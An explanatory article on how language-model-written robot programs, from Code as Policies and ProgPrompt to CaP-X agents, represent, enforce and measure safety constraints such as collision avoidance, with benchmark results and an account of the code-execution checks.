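# Robot control programs written by language models, and how they handle constraints

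## What is a robot program written by a language model, and what counts as a constraint?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, including computer code. Since 2022 robotics researchers have used such models to write the programs that control robots. A person types an instruction, such as "bring the red book on the table to the sofa". The model writes a short program, and the robot's computer runs it to move the wheels and arm. Researchers call this approach code as policies, after the Google system that introduced it. It is attractive because a robot can attempt a task that no engineer has programmed and nobody has demonstrated. The difficulty is that an instruction can leave out things the robot should also do or avoid. In this example, the robot should not knock over the vase on the side table, but the instruction does not mention the vase.

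### Three ways to obtain a policy

A policy is a rule that maps what a robot perceives to what it does next. A recording of one successful movement only repeats that movement. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Brown University, illustrates the difference with the book-and-sofa task. If the book has slid ten centimetres to the left, a robot replaying a recording closes its gripper on air, while a robot using a policy that receives current camera images can still reach the book.

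The oldest way to get a policy is to have an engineer write it. *Robots That Write Their Own Code* (Liang and Zeng, 2022) describes the usual ingredients: code that detects objects, commands that move the motors, and feedback loops that correct the motion. Each new task takes time and needs an expert. This is workable in factories because, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out, designers arrange a production line so that nothing unexpected happens, whereas a kitchen isn't arranged that way.

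Engineers can also train a neural network on demonstrations. An expert steers the robot through a task many times while the system stores camera images and motor commands, and the network learns to produce the commands from the images. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes this as a learned mapping that replaces hand-designed rules. A network that also takes a written instruction as input is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. According to *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), such networks are competent only within the range of their demonstrations, and people can hardly inspect or correct the decisions made inside them.

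In a code-as-policies system, a language model writes the policy as a program. The program calls primitives, which are ready-made functions such as "locate this object" or "move the gripper here". For the book, it might call one primitive to get the book's coordinates, pass them to another that moves the gripper, and call a third to close the gripper. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that this works on real robots without any training on robot data. A person can read and change the program before it runs.

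In practice, systems combine these routes. A primitive may be a trained network, and engineers wrote most of the others. Quartey therefore sorts systems by what the learned model outputs: motor commands, a choice among skills, a program, or a formal statement of the task. The type of output determines which decisions a person can examine separately.

Just before the switch to code, language models chose a robot's actions from a fixed list. SayCan, a system built at Google and described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), gave a mobile robot a list of skills, meaning stored routines for subtasks such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the can". For each skill, the language model estimated how likely it was to be a useful next step for the instruction, and a second network estimated how likely it was to succeed from the robot's current situation. The system multiplied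 the two numbers, ran the skill with the highest product, added it to the record of steps and repeated this until "done" scored highest. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the system planned correctly for 84% and the robot carried out 74%; in a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. The system struggled with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple, though prompting the model to write out an explanation first helped in some examples. It could also use only the skills on its list, so moving a can "a bit to the right" required a skill for exactly that, whereas a program can read the can's position and add ten centimetres.

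### Goals and constraints

The state of the robot and its surroundings at time step t, written s_t, consists of the robot's position, its joint angles, and the position of each object. A run starts at s_0 and ends at s_T.

- A goal is a set G of acceptable final states. The run achieves it if s_T ∈ G.
- A constraint is a set U of forbidden states. The run respects it if s_t ∉ U for every t from 0 to T.

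Suppose somebody has varnished a strip of floor between the table and the sofa, and the robot must stay off it until it dries. G contains every state in which the red book lies on the sofa. U contains every state in which a wheel touches the strip. The robot picks up the book at step 20, drives across the varnish from step 40 to step 55, and puts the book down at step 100. The final state s_100 lies in G, so the run achieved its goal. The sixteen states from s_40 to s_55 lie in U, so the run also broke the constraint, which a check of the final state alone would miss.

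The final state shows whether the run reached the goal, and a robot that drops the book can pick it up again. Checking a constraint requires a record of the whole run, because a violation at any point counts, whatever the robot does afterward.

*Trust the PRoC3S* (Curtis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly this definition for programs that language models write. Each constraint is a function that takes a state and returns true if the state violates it, so U is the set of states for which at least one function returns true. A valid plan ends in the goal set and passes through no state in U. The spacing of the time steps matters because the formal definition counts only one state after each completed skill, and a robot could cross the whole varnished strip between two of those states. The paper's collision check, however, also covers the robot's motion.

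Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can express both conditions in one line. If g means "the book is on the sofa" and b means "a wheel is on the varnish", the task is (not b) until (g and not b). Quartey gives this form for avoiding something on the way to a goal, and explains that the end point matters because a run that has been safe so far does not prove that the robot will stay safe indefinitely. Requirements about order, such as visiting the kitchen before the fridge, fit the scheme only if the state includes a record of what has already happened.

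### Where constraints come from

A user may state a constraint outright, such as "never enter the office". This defines a keep-out region, a part of space that neither the robot nor anything it carries may enter. The system's designer must still turn the sentence into a set U, which means deciding which room is the office and whether an arm that reaches through the doorway counts as entering.

The robot's body and the scene impose constraints regardless of what the user asks for. Curtis and colleagues check whether the arm can reach the required position, whether the motion causes a collision, whether the grasp is stable, and whether a placed object will stay put. Software can compute these from a geometric model, but the model must be updated as things change. Once the gripper holds a tray, for example, the tray is part of the moving body, and a gap that was wide enough before may now be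 too narrow. An attempt to reach too far usually fails and so shows up in the success rate, but a robot can break a glass in a collision and still complete the task.

People also expect a robot to respect some constraints that nobody has stated. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) gives the example of a robot carrying a cup of water over a laptop. The path is free of obstacles and the cup arrives, but most laptop owners would object. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that someone who tells a robot to "clean the kitchen" implicitly expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a benchmark for language models that control robots through code, a harmless request to wipe a power strip becomes dangerous because the robot uses a wet cloth.

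Once a person has put an unstated constraint into words, an engineer can often formalise it. *Semantic constraints to represent common sense required in household actions* (2021) describes such constraints as hidden human intentions, and formalises "do not spill" as a geometric rule that a full cup may rotate only about the vertical axis during transport. The state must also contain the relevant facts. If s_t contains only positions and shapes, it is the same for a full cup and an empty one, so no choice of U can forbid carrying a full cup over a laptop while allowing an empty one. Sinha and colleagues consider it extremely hard to define a state that captures both geometry and meaning, and infeasible to list all the common-sense constraints in advance.

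These categories overlap. A user may say "mind the vase", a collision checker may protect the vase without being told to, and any guest would expect the robot to avoid it. Sorting constraints by origin is still useful because it determines whether U must come from the user, the geometric model, or someone who has not yet thought of the constraint.

### Hard and soft constraints

Under the strict definition above, one forbidden state anywhere in the run breaks the constraint. Control engineers also use weaker versions. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) start from a function c that is zero or negative when the constraint holds. If a gripper must stay at least ten centimetres from a vase, for example, c could be ten centimetres minus the distance between them. They then distinguish three levels.

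A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every step. A probabilistic constraint requires c ≤ 0 with probability at least p. A soft constraint only encourages compliance. One version lets the system exceed the limit by an amount ε, with a penalty that grows with ε. Another caps the expected total violation over a run, so an occasional run can have a large violation as long as the average stays low.

A probabilistic constraint can apply to each step or to the whole sequence of steps. Brunke and colleagues apply it to each step. If a robot has a 99% chance of meeting the constraint at each of 100 steps, and the steps are independent, its chance of meeting it throughout is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a stricter form, in which the entire sequence of states must stay inside a safe set with the required probability.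 The stricter form is the relevant one when damage is irreversible, as when a robot breaks a vase.

Engineers soften some constraints because a hard one can leave the robot with no permitted move. If somebody pushes the vase to within five centimetres of a stationary gripper, the ten-centimetre rule is already broken, and an optimiser that treats the rule as hard finds no solution. If the rule is soft, the optimiser can still compute a move away from the vase. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) adds that in convex problems, a mathematically well-behaved class, a large enough penalty for violations gives the same answer as the hard constraint whenever the hard constraint can be met. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a car crash, and soft ones for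 preferences and for slips that the system can recover from, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit. Hard constraints also require accurate models and make the robot behave more cautiously.

A sentence in a language model's prompt is at best a soft constraint of unknown strength, because it has no inequality or penalty weight.

### Measuring success and safety together

Robot experiments have traditionally counted only whether the robot achieved its goal. SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that came out with *VLSA* (2025), also watches an obstacle. Each task has one extra household object, such as a wine bottle or a moka pot, either close to the target or in the path along which the arm would naturally carry it. The evaluation software treats the obstacle as disturbed if it moves by more than one millimetre at any point in the episode, that is, in one attempt at the task. Xu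 and colleagues report three figures on this basis:

- Task success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot achieves the goal.
- Collision-avoidance rate is the share of episodes in which no obstacle is disturbed.
- Safe success rate is the share of episodes that meet both conditions.

*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains VLAs to avoid collisions, uses the same three measures. Neither task success nor collision avoidance is informative alone. A robot can avoid every collision by never moving, and one that sweeps the bottle off the table may still complete every task. The two rates together don't determine the safe success rate either. If task success is 80% and collision avoidance is 90%, the safe success rate is between 70% and 80%. If both are 50%, it could be anything from zero to 50%, depending on how many of the successful episodes are also free of collisions.

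The one-millimetre rule is a strict test of whether objects move, but it tests nothing else. A gripper that scrapes along a heavy pot without shifting it would pass, as would an arm that carries water over a laptop. The collision-avoidance rate therefore measures compliance with one physical constraint, and a high score is not evidence that a robot respects unstated constraints.

### What "built-in" would mean

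A system has built-in constraint handling if some part of it enforces the constraint whatever program the language model writes. One test is to imagine the worst program the model could produce. If the wheel controller rejects every command that would take the robot into the office, the robot stays out even when running that program. A line the model writes to check the distance to the office is not built-in handling, because the model could write another program without it.

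This kind of enforcement still depends on accurate information. If the controller's map places the office wall half a metre from its true position, the controller will enforce the wrong boundary. A controller can also satisfy any keep-out rule by keeping the robot still, so a fair test has to count the runs in which the robot completes its task without breaking the rule.

When Liang and Zeng announced Code as Policies, they suggested safety checks that limit the primitives a program can call, and said that making new combinations of primitives equally safe would need more work. For example, a program may be allowed to lift a full cup of water and to move the gripper across the desk. A check that examines each call separately will approve both, even though together they carry the water over the laptop.

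## How does Code as Policies turn a sentence into robot motion?

In Code as Policies, Liang and colleagues send a short text ending in the user's instruction to OpenAI's Codex, a language model that specialises in program code, and run the Python code it returns. The text adapts Codex to a particular robot, and the functions that the code calls move the arm.

### The prompt

A language model continues the text it receives, so Code as Policies writes the prompt as the start of a Python file, which makes a robot program the likely continuation. The prompt has two parts, which the paper calls hints and examples.

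Hints tell the model which functions exist. The smallest tabletop prompt has a single hint, a line that imports `get_pos` and `put_first_on_second`. The first function returns an object's position on the table as two coordinates. The second picks up an object and puts it on a target, which can be another object or a pair of coordinates. The prompt includes the functions' names and examples of their use, but not the code inside them, so the names matter a good deal. More specific names gave more consistent programs, as did markers such as `_np` at the end of a variable name, which identifies it as an array from the numerical library NumPy.

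Each example pairs an instruction with the code that carries it out. The instruction is a comment, a line starting with `#` that Python ignores. The smallest prompt has two examples. One puts a gray block on a gray bowl, and the other moves a purple bowl left by adding `[-0.3, 0]` to its position. Each example begins with a list of the objects on the table. Mistakes in the examples spread to the output, so when the model writes faulty code, Liang and colleagues advise checking the prompt for bugs first.

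The new instruction goes at the end, again as a comment, and Codex writes the code to follow it. The researchers set the model to always choose the most likely next piece of text instead of sampling at random. The system can also keep earlier instructions and their code in the prompt, so a user can say "undo that". But the model may start to ignore the early examples after ten or more instructions in a row, according to the notes for the public demo, *Code as Policies Tabletop Manipulation Interactive Demo*.

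### One instruction, line by line

Suppose a red block and a blue bowl are on the table. The user tells the robot to move the block to the right, 5 cm at a time, while it is left of the bowl. With the two-example prompt, Codex produced this loop (line numbers added):

```
while get_pos('red block')[0] < get_pos('blue bowl')[0]:  # line 1
    target_pos = get_pos('red block') + [0.05, 0]         # line 2
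    put_first_on_second('red block', target_pos)          # line 3
```

Line 1 looks up both positions and compares their first coordinates, which increase from left to right. As long as the block's coordinate is smaller, Python runs lines 2 and 3 and then returns to line 1. Neither example in the prompt contains a loop, so the loop must come from the model's training on other people's code.

Line 2 looks up the block's position again and adds 0.05 to the first coordinate. The prompt showed only a leftward move, with a negative number and no unit, so Codex had to infer that right is positive and that the coordinates are in metres. It was correct on both here. On a robot that measures in millimetres, the same line would run without an error but move the block only 0.05 millimetres.

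Line 3 moves the arm to pick up the block and put it down at the new position.

If the block starts at 0.12 and the bowl is at 0.25, the first pass puts the block at 0.17, the second at 0.22 and the third at 0.27. The loop ends after these three pick-and-place movements because 0.27 is not less than 0.25. The program measures the block's position on every pass, so it can recover from some errors. If the gripper drops the block where it picked it up, the next pass repeats the move, but if the gripper can never lift the block, the loop never ends.

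The coordinates mark the centres of the objects. A bowl 12 cm wide in the same row as the block would extend from 0.19 to 0.31, so the second move would already drop the block into it, which the user may or may not mind. The loop checks only whether the block is still to the left, not what lies at the new position.

### What happens inside the function calls

On the real tabletop robot, a position function passes a camera image and the object's name to MDETR, an off-the-shelf network that finds objects from a written description. MDETR marks the object's pixels, and the software combines them with depth readings and the camera's known location to calculate the object's coordinates. Liang and colleagues attribute many of their real-world failures to inaccurate detections. MDETR also found the blocks more reliably under the name "square" than under "block".

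The pick-and-place function is an ordinary script written by engineers. On the real robot, it moves a suction gripper directly above the object, lowers the gripper until it touches something, and turns on the suction. It then moves the gripper above the target, lowers it again and releases the object. The simulator code that Liang and colleagues published in November 2022 uses a two-fingered gripper and fixed heights. The gripper approaches at 20 cm, lifts the object, travels to a point 15 cm above the target and descends a millimetre at a time until it makes contact. The generated program supplies only the start and end positions and cannot change these heights. The *Code as Policies Tabletop Manipulation Interactive Demo* lists as a known limitation that the function does not check for collisions, so the arm may hit something when the table is crowded.

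More complicated instructions need more than one prompt. The project page by Liang and colleagues lists five for the tabletop robot: one for the user's instruction, one each for object names, positions and questions, and one for writing missing functions. The generated code connects them through function calls with plain-language arguments. A program might call `parse_position('a point 5cm below the red block')`. This sends the phrase to the model with the prompt for positions, and the model writes a second small program that calculates the point and stores it in `ret_val`. The system then returns that value to the first program. The model can therefore be writing code while the robot is partway through a task. Jacky Liang (2022), the paper's first author, explains in a separate article, also called *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, that the prompts are divided this way because language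 models tend to do better when a prompt covers only one type of task.

### Functions that do not exist yet

Sometimes the generated code calls a function that nobody has written. Python would normally stop with an error. Code as Policies instead asks the model to write the missing function, a procedure that Liang and colleagues call hierarchical code generation:

1. The system parses the program into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its parts, and finds every function call.
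2. It looks for each function among those already available.
3. For a missing function, it sends the name and arguments to the model, using the prompt for writing functions.
4. It examines the new function in the same way, and fills any gaps there before it returns to the original program.

One instruction in Code as Policies concerns blocks larger than a certain area. The model's first program calls `get_objs_bigger_than_area_th`, which does not exist, so the model writes it. The new code calls `get_obj_bbox_area`, which does not exist either, so the model writes that too, multiplying the width and height of the object's bounding box. To get the corners of the box, it calls `get_obj_bbox_xyxy`, which is available, so the process stops. This order is called depth-first because the system follows one chain of missing functions to its end before starting another. The prompt does not specify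 what `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` returns, and the model infers from the last four letters of the name that it will get two pairs of coordinates.

With this procedure, engineers don't have to write out every detail in the examples, and programs can reuse the new functions later. But a function's name is its only specification, and no test checks that the finished function matches its name before the robot uses it.

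To measure the benefit, Liang and colleagues made RoboCodeGen, a set of 37 programming problems about geometry and robot control. A typical problem is to find the closest point in a set or to check whether one box contains another. A solution is correct if it passes tests written by people. The largest Codex model solved 35 problems (95%) with hierarchical generation and 30 (81%) when it had to write everything in one function. A smaller Codex model improved only from 54% to 57%. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 general programming problems, the large model scored 53.0% with the method and 50.6% with a comparable prompt for ordinary code. The method could make little difference there because the model called a function that had not been defined in only 6.5% of the problems.

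### The check before execution

Before running a program, the system checks that it contains no import statements, no special names that begin with a double underscore, and no calls to `exec` or `eval`. An import could load a library for deleting files or opening network connections. Names with double underscores give access to Python's internal machinery, which a program could use to get around the other restrictions. `exec` and `eval` run text as code, so a program could use them to run a forbidden command assembled from harmless-looking pieces.

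If the program passes, the system hands it to Python's `exec` along with two dictionaries. One contains the functions the program may call. The other starts empty and collects the variables and functions the program creates.

The published demo code does this rather crudely. It searches the program's text for "import" and for a double underscore, and replaces `exec` and `eval` with functions that do nothing. A program that made the robot say "this block is important" would therefore fail the check.

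These rules protect the computer but don't check the robot's motion. If 0.05 in the loop above were changed to 5, the program would tell the arm to put the block five metres away and would still pass, as would the loop that never ends. Any protection against a bad movement has to come from the functions the program calls or from the robot's own controller. The kitchen robot had some protection because its navigation functions use the robot's internal motion planner to reach a position, but the tabletop demo's pick-and-place function has no collision check. A later section covers where a system could enforce limits on motion.

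### What the 2022 experiments measured

The main experiment used a simulated arm with coloured blocks and bowls. Liang and colleagues used 14 instruction templates, eight from earlier work and six new ones, and ran 50 trials of each task. In each trial they filled in the template with attributes, such as a colour or a corner of the table. Long-horizon tasks, such as putting every block in a different corner, need several moves. Spatial-geometric tasks, such as placing blocks along a diagonal line, require the program to work out a position.

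The researchers compared the system with CLIPort, a neural network they trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and with a language model that planned in ordinary English. In the table, "new" means that the instruction or attribute had not appeared in the prompt or in CLIPort's training.

| Instructions | Attributes | Task family | CLIPort | English planner | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
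| Familiar | Familiar | Long-horizon | 78.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| Familiar | Familiar | Spatial-geometric | 97.3% | not applicable | 89.3% |
| Familiar | New | Long-horizon | 36.8% | 88.0% | 97.6% |
| Familiar | New | Spatial-geometric | 0% | not applicable | 73.3% |
| New | New | Long-horizon | 0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| New | New | Spatial-geometric | 1.3% | not applicable | 62.0% |

CLIPort did better on spatial tasks that it had trained on. When both the instruction and the attributes were new, it almost never completed a task, while Code as Policies completed 80% of the long-horizon trials and 62% of the spatial ones. This was the strongest evidence at the time that a general language model could handle robot instructions it had no examples of.

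Each system had an advantage in this comparison. In the simulator, Code as Policies received object positions from a scripted detector, while CLIPort had to work from images. The experiment therefore tested how well Code as Policies interpreted instructions and calculated positions, but left out most of the difficulty of perception. CLIPort received a signal from the simulator when it had succeeded and could stop. Without that signal, its score on familiar long-horizon tasks dropped from 78.8% to 18.4%.

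The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With new instructions and attributes, Code as Policies put blocks in a line in 90% of trials, but placed a block a given distance to one side of a bowl in only 38%. It put blocks in bowls of a different colour in 60% of trials, against 92% for the English planner. With 50 trials, a success rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so small differences between individual tasks mean little, but the 32-point gap with the English planner is too large to dismiss.

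Writing code does help the model calculate. In a separate test, the researchers gave it a list of object positions and asked 51 questions, such as which block was closest to the blue bowl. The model answered 35% correctly when it replied directly, 58% when it reasoned step by step in English and 98% when it wrote code.

Liang and colleagues also showed the system on real robots. One arm drew shapes on a whiteboard, another arranged blocks and toy food, and a mobile robot moved around an office kitchen. The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations because open-ended tasks are hard to evaluate and the team had no comparable system to measure against.

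All the simulator figures are task success rates. The paper doesn't report how often the arm hit something or moved an object it should have left alone, or how often it completed a task without doing either. The published version of the simulator would have revealed little about these errors anyway, because it starts the objects at least 15 cm apart and fixes the bowls to the table, so the arm can't knock them over.

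### Limits that the researchers stated

A program can do only what its functions allow. In 2022, Liang and colleagues knew of no vision model that could tell whether a path was "bumpy", so a program could not respond to a complaint about bumpiness. The prompts also had room for only a handful of adjustable settings per function. Code as Policies had difficulty with instructions much longer or more abstract than its examples. The tabletop system would have struggled to "build a house with the blocks", because no example showed how to build a three-dimensional structure.

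Code as Policies also assumes that every instruction is feasible. A published copy of the tabletop prompt includes a request to cut the bowls in half, and the matching code makes the robot reply that it can only move objects around. The model may imitate this reply to a similar request, but the system has no separate test of whether a task is possible. None of the about thirty instructions in the prompt tells the robot to keep away from something.

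Nobody can tell in advance whether a generated program will be correct. A programmer would normally write tests, and on HumanEval the model's chance of producing at least one correct solution rose above 90% with 100 attempts. Liang and colleagues considered testing impractical for a robot that has to carry out a new instruction immediately, since somebody would first have to write the tests. In a separate article, Liang expected that such systems would probably not be trustworthy enough for real products until developers could reliably test and limit what the models write.

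Another weakness Liang mentions there is that the model gets no feedback on its code. The loop with the red block responds to the scene because it measures the block's position on every pass. But Codex has finished writing by then, and it receives no report if the program fails. Later coding agents add that feedback.

### ProgPrompt and its assertions

Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022) developed a similar design, *ProgPrompt*, in the same year. Its prompt is also the start of a Python program, with lists of available actions and objects and a few complete examples. For the task "microwave salmon", the model receives the name of an unfinished function, `microwave_salmon`, and writes its body. Comments divide the plan into stages.

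ProgPrompt adds assertions, which are conditions the program checks before an action. For example, before the robot grabs the salmon, the program checks that the robot is close to it and, if not, sends the robot to find it. Before the robot puts the salmon in the microwave, the program checks that the door is open and opens it if necessary. In the simulated household used for testing, a language model also evaluates each condition. It receives the assertion and the relevant facts from the simulator, and outputs yes or no.

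Across ten tasks with five runs each, GPT-3's plans succeeded in 34% of runs with assertions and 28% without them. Results varied enough between runs to make that difference uncertain. When the prompt had no explanatory comments, the success rates were 30% with assertions and 18% without. GPT-3 also left out some necessary checks. For example, it might find an object in a cabinet but not plan to open the cabinet door.

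These assertions check preconditions, the things that must be true for the next action to work. Each one runs once, when the program reaches it, so it can't detect a problem during the movement that follows. The model also writes the assertions, so a plan checks that a vase is being kept upright only if the model included that assertion.

Singh and colleagues also tried ProgPrompt on a real robot arm, which placed fruit and bottles on plates and in bowls and boxes. They left out the assertions because their equipment couldn't reliably track the state of the scene. A separate trained network inside the pick-and-place function handled collision avoidance, regardless of the plan the language model had written.

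## What do current coding agents add, and what do they still depend on?

In the 2022 systems, the language model wrote a program but received no feedback on whether it worked. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the result and writes another. It does this through a harness, the software around the model: the tools it can call, its memory, the checks on its output and the loop that runs its code.

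Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed *CaP-X* to separate the agent's contribution from that of the engineers who write its functions. A function such as `put_first_on_second` already solves much of a tabletop task, so the success of Code as Policies did not show how well a model can control a robot with less help. CaP-X consists of a test environment, a benchmark, an agent and a training method.

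### How a turn works

The environment, CaP-Gym, contains 187 simulated tasks from three existing collections: 7 from Robosuite, 130 from LIBERO-PRO and 50 from BEHAVIOR. An agent works on a task in turns:

1. The agent receives observations of the scene.
2. It writes a Python program.
3. The environment runs the program to the end.
4. The agent reads the results, then writes another program or declares the task finished.

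Nobody resets the scene between turns, so an object that the robot has pushed aside stays there.

In one run, the robot had to pick up a red cube, but its first grasp failed. In the next turn, the agent wrote a program that found the cube in the camera image and estimated its height from the depth readings. If the cube was more than 15 cm up, the program would report success. Otherwise it would open the gripper, move the arm out of the way to get a better view, and try a new grasp.

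The model can't react in the middle of a turn. If the arm tips over a glass in the first second, the program keeps running, and the model gets information about the accident only afterward, if at all.

### What the benchmark found

Fu and colleagues tested 12 models on seven tasks: lifting a cube, stacking two cubes, restacking cubes, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each task had 100 trials per tier, where a tier specifies which functions the program can call and what feedback the agent gets.

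| Tier | Functions | Source of object positions | Feedback between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Simulator's exact data | Single turn |
| S2 | High-level | Camera images | Single turn |
| S3 | Low-level, with usage examples | Camera images | Single turn |
| S4 | Low-level, without examples | Camera images | Single turn |
| M1 | High-level | Camera images | Printed output and error messages |
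| M2 | High-level | Camera images | As M1, plus the current image |
| M3 | High-level | Camera images | As M1, plus a description in words |
| M4 | Low-level, with usage examples | Camera images | As M3 |

A program can get a suitable grasp on the green cube in one line of code using high-level functions, but with low-level functions it has to find the cube's pixels, get candidate grasps, choose one, convert it to the robot's coordinates and calculate the joint angles.

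For comparison, seven of the paper's authors wrote programs with the same functions. Their programs succeeded in 88.5% of single-turn trials on average, and no model matched that in a single turn. But the models had only one attempt in the single-turn tiers, whereas the authors tested and corrected their programs. This took them less than a day for lifting or stacking cubes, and two to three weeks each for the peg and the handover.

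Success fell steadily from S1 to S4, as Fu and colleagues removed exact positions, then high-level functions, then examples. Some of the low-level programs didn't run, and usage examples helped almost every model, but coding errors explained only part of the decline. In the restacking task, the models didn't write code to check how the cubes were arranged before moving them, so the researchers evaluated that task only with multiple turns.

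Printed output and error messages improved the results of most models. Adding the raw camera image gave worse results than text alone, possibly because training seldom combines writing code with looking at pictures of physical actions. The best feedback came from a separate vision-language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which described the scene in words before the first turn, then reported after each turn what had changed and whether the task was complete. When Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the code, it did better with low-level functions and these descriptions (M4) than with high-level functions in a single turn (S2). Repeated attempts can therefore make up for some missing functions, but they take longer. A cube-stacking trial took 20 seconds in S2 and 114 seconds in M3.

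### CaP-Agent0

Fu and colleagues used these findings to build CaP-Agent0, an agent that needs no extra training. It uses low-level functions and the written scene descriptions, and adds two things.

The first is a skill library. The researchers collected the successful S3 programs from all 12 models, extracted the helper functions the models had written, and used Gemini 3 Pro to pick out those that recurred. This produced nine functions. Most convert between coordinate systems or turn depth images into points in space, one selects a grasp from above, and none checks for obstacles.

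The second addition is writing several programs in parallel. In each turn, the system requests nine candidate programs, either all from one model or three each from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another model call combines them into one program. The combined programs tended to include fallbacks for failures that had not happened yet, while a single model usually added a fallback after a failure.

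The three-model version succeeded in 97% of trials at lifting a cube, 98% at stacking, 100% at wiping and 89% at restacking. Its success rate was 74% on the two-arm lift, 20% on the handover and 0% on peg insertion, for an average of 68% across the seven tasks. It equalled or beat the human-written programs on four of them. When the prompt told the agent to verify its work more strictly, the average fell slightly to 65%.

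In a task on a real robot arm, the user asked the agent to put a blue cube on top of a yellow one. The blue cube was at the bottom of a tower, under the yellow cube and a green one, and the agent worked out that it had to take the tower apart first. Its program put the green cube 20 cm to one side and the yellow cube 20 cm to the other, without checking whether either spot was free. If a phone had been lying in one of those spots, the program would have tried to put a cube down on it.

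CaP-Agent0 was tested on 30 LIBERO-PRO tasks in which either the objects' positions or the instructions had been changed. Its average success rate ranged from 12% to 26% across groups of tasks. The strongest vision-language-action model, π0.5, did better on two of the three groups with moved objects, but almost never succeeded when the instruction changed.

Some of CaP-Agent0's failures came from the functions it called. For example, when a program looked for the alphabet soup can, the vision model often marked the tomato sauce can instead. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that this is a general weakness of CaP-X, because its programs rely on what the perception functions return and errors accumulate from one call to the next. If ten independent calls each succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. The agent can retry functions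 or combine them in new ways, but their accuracy still limits the result. CaP-Agent0's retries show that a program can check some outcomes, such as the height of a cube, but it has no such check for an object the agent hasn't considered.

### What CaP-RL trains the model to do

CaP-RL uses reinforcement learning to improve the model that writes the programs. The model writes several programs for a task, the simulator runs and scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, on three tasks. During training, they gave it exact object positions so that vision errors wouldn't lower a correct program's score. They then tested it with camera images.

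| Programs | Cube lift, simulated | Cube stack, simulated | Spill wipe, simulated | Cube lift, real arm | Cube stack, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 4% | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| After training | 80% | 44% | 93% | 84% | 76% |
| Human experts | 93% | 73% | 100% | 92% | 84% |

The simulated results come from 100 trials per task and the real-world ones from 25. Before training, the model often skipped a step. One of its programs for stacking a red cube on a green one moved the gripper over the green cube and opened the gripper without having picked up the red cube. After training, its program picked up the red cube first and calculated the stacking height from the sizes of both cubes.

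This training is driven by what Fu and colleagues call the environment reward, a number the simulator assigns to the outcome of a run. They describe it as a measure of progress on the task, but give no formula and mention no penalty for touching or moving other objects. Unless the simulator's scoring includes such a penalty, a program that lifts the cube and knocks over a cup gets the same score as one that lifts the cube without touching the cup.

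### Does CaP-X avoid collisions?

Fu and colleagues write that programs in CaP-Gym call motion planners or inverse kinematics solvers, and that these can handle collision checking. An inverse kinematics solver calculates the joint angles that put the gripper in a given position and orientation. It doesn't determine the path the arm takes to get there, so the arm may still knock a bottle off the table.

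The functions that the benchmark provides do less than that description suggests. A low-level program moves a single arm with `solve_ik`, which calculates joint angles, and `move_to_joints`, which moves the arm to them. Neither accepts an obstacle as input. The published code loads a trajectory planner at startup but leaves it out of the list of functions that programs may call. The high-level functions are built from the low-level ones.

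In LIBERO-PRO, objects partly hid one another from the camera, so the system often chose tilted grasps, and without collision-aware planning the arm often knocked over other objects. Fu and colleagues report this as one reason grasps failed. As future work, they propose functions that accept constraints and plan around obstacles. One of their real robots, the AgiBot G1, has a movement function with an optional limit on contact force, but the program has to specify it.

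CaP-X reports whether the code ran, how much reward it earned and whether the task succeeded. For mobile robots, it also reports whether the robot got within a metre of its target. Its success rates do not separate clean runs from runs in which the robot hit something else, so CaP-Agent0's 98% success rate at stacking cubes does not show how often it stacked them safely.

### Borrowed networks, stored skills and practice on the real robot

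CaP-Agent0's failure to insert a single peg is typical of control programs. Inserting and pouring require continuous small corrections based on what the camera sees, and a few lines of geometry do this badly. According to Gao and colleagues, Harness VLA passes such steps to a frozen VLA, a trained network that the agent can call and retry as a function. It uses ordinary geometric functions for the other steps and learns from past runs when each function works. The agent decides when to call the VLA, but the VLA chooses the movements, so a rule in the program about keeping away from a vase does not affect them unless another part of the system enforces it.

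ASPIRE extends the idea of a skill library. Gao and colleagues group it with systems that discover reusable skills and store them outside the language model, without changing its weights. New programs can build on these skills, but they also repeat any omissions in them. If a stored skill for moving a cup ignores nearby objects, every program that calls it will ignore them too.

In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), an agent develops a program through trials on the real robot and then freezes it. During development, the agent can run the program, ask a person to demonstrate a step by guiding the robot's arms, or test a change in simulation. People may reset the scene up to ten times per task. The frozen program then runs with live camera input and without a language model. On eight tasks with 30 trials each, the frozen programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%). Average execution times ranged from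 about one minute to just over two.

The team compared ways of developing a program for plugging in a charger:

| Help available during development | Success of the frozen program |
|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 60% |
| Advice and videos of human hands on request | 73% |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, all given at the start | 53% |
| Advice and robot demonstrations on request | 87% |
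| The same, plus simulation on request | 100% |
| Robot demonstrations first, then practice only in simulation | 0% |

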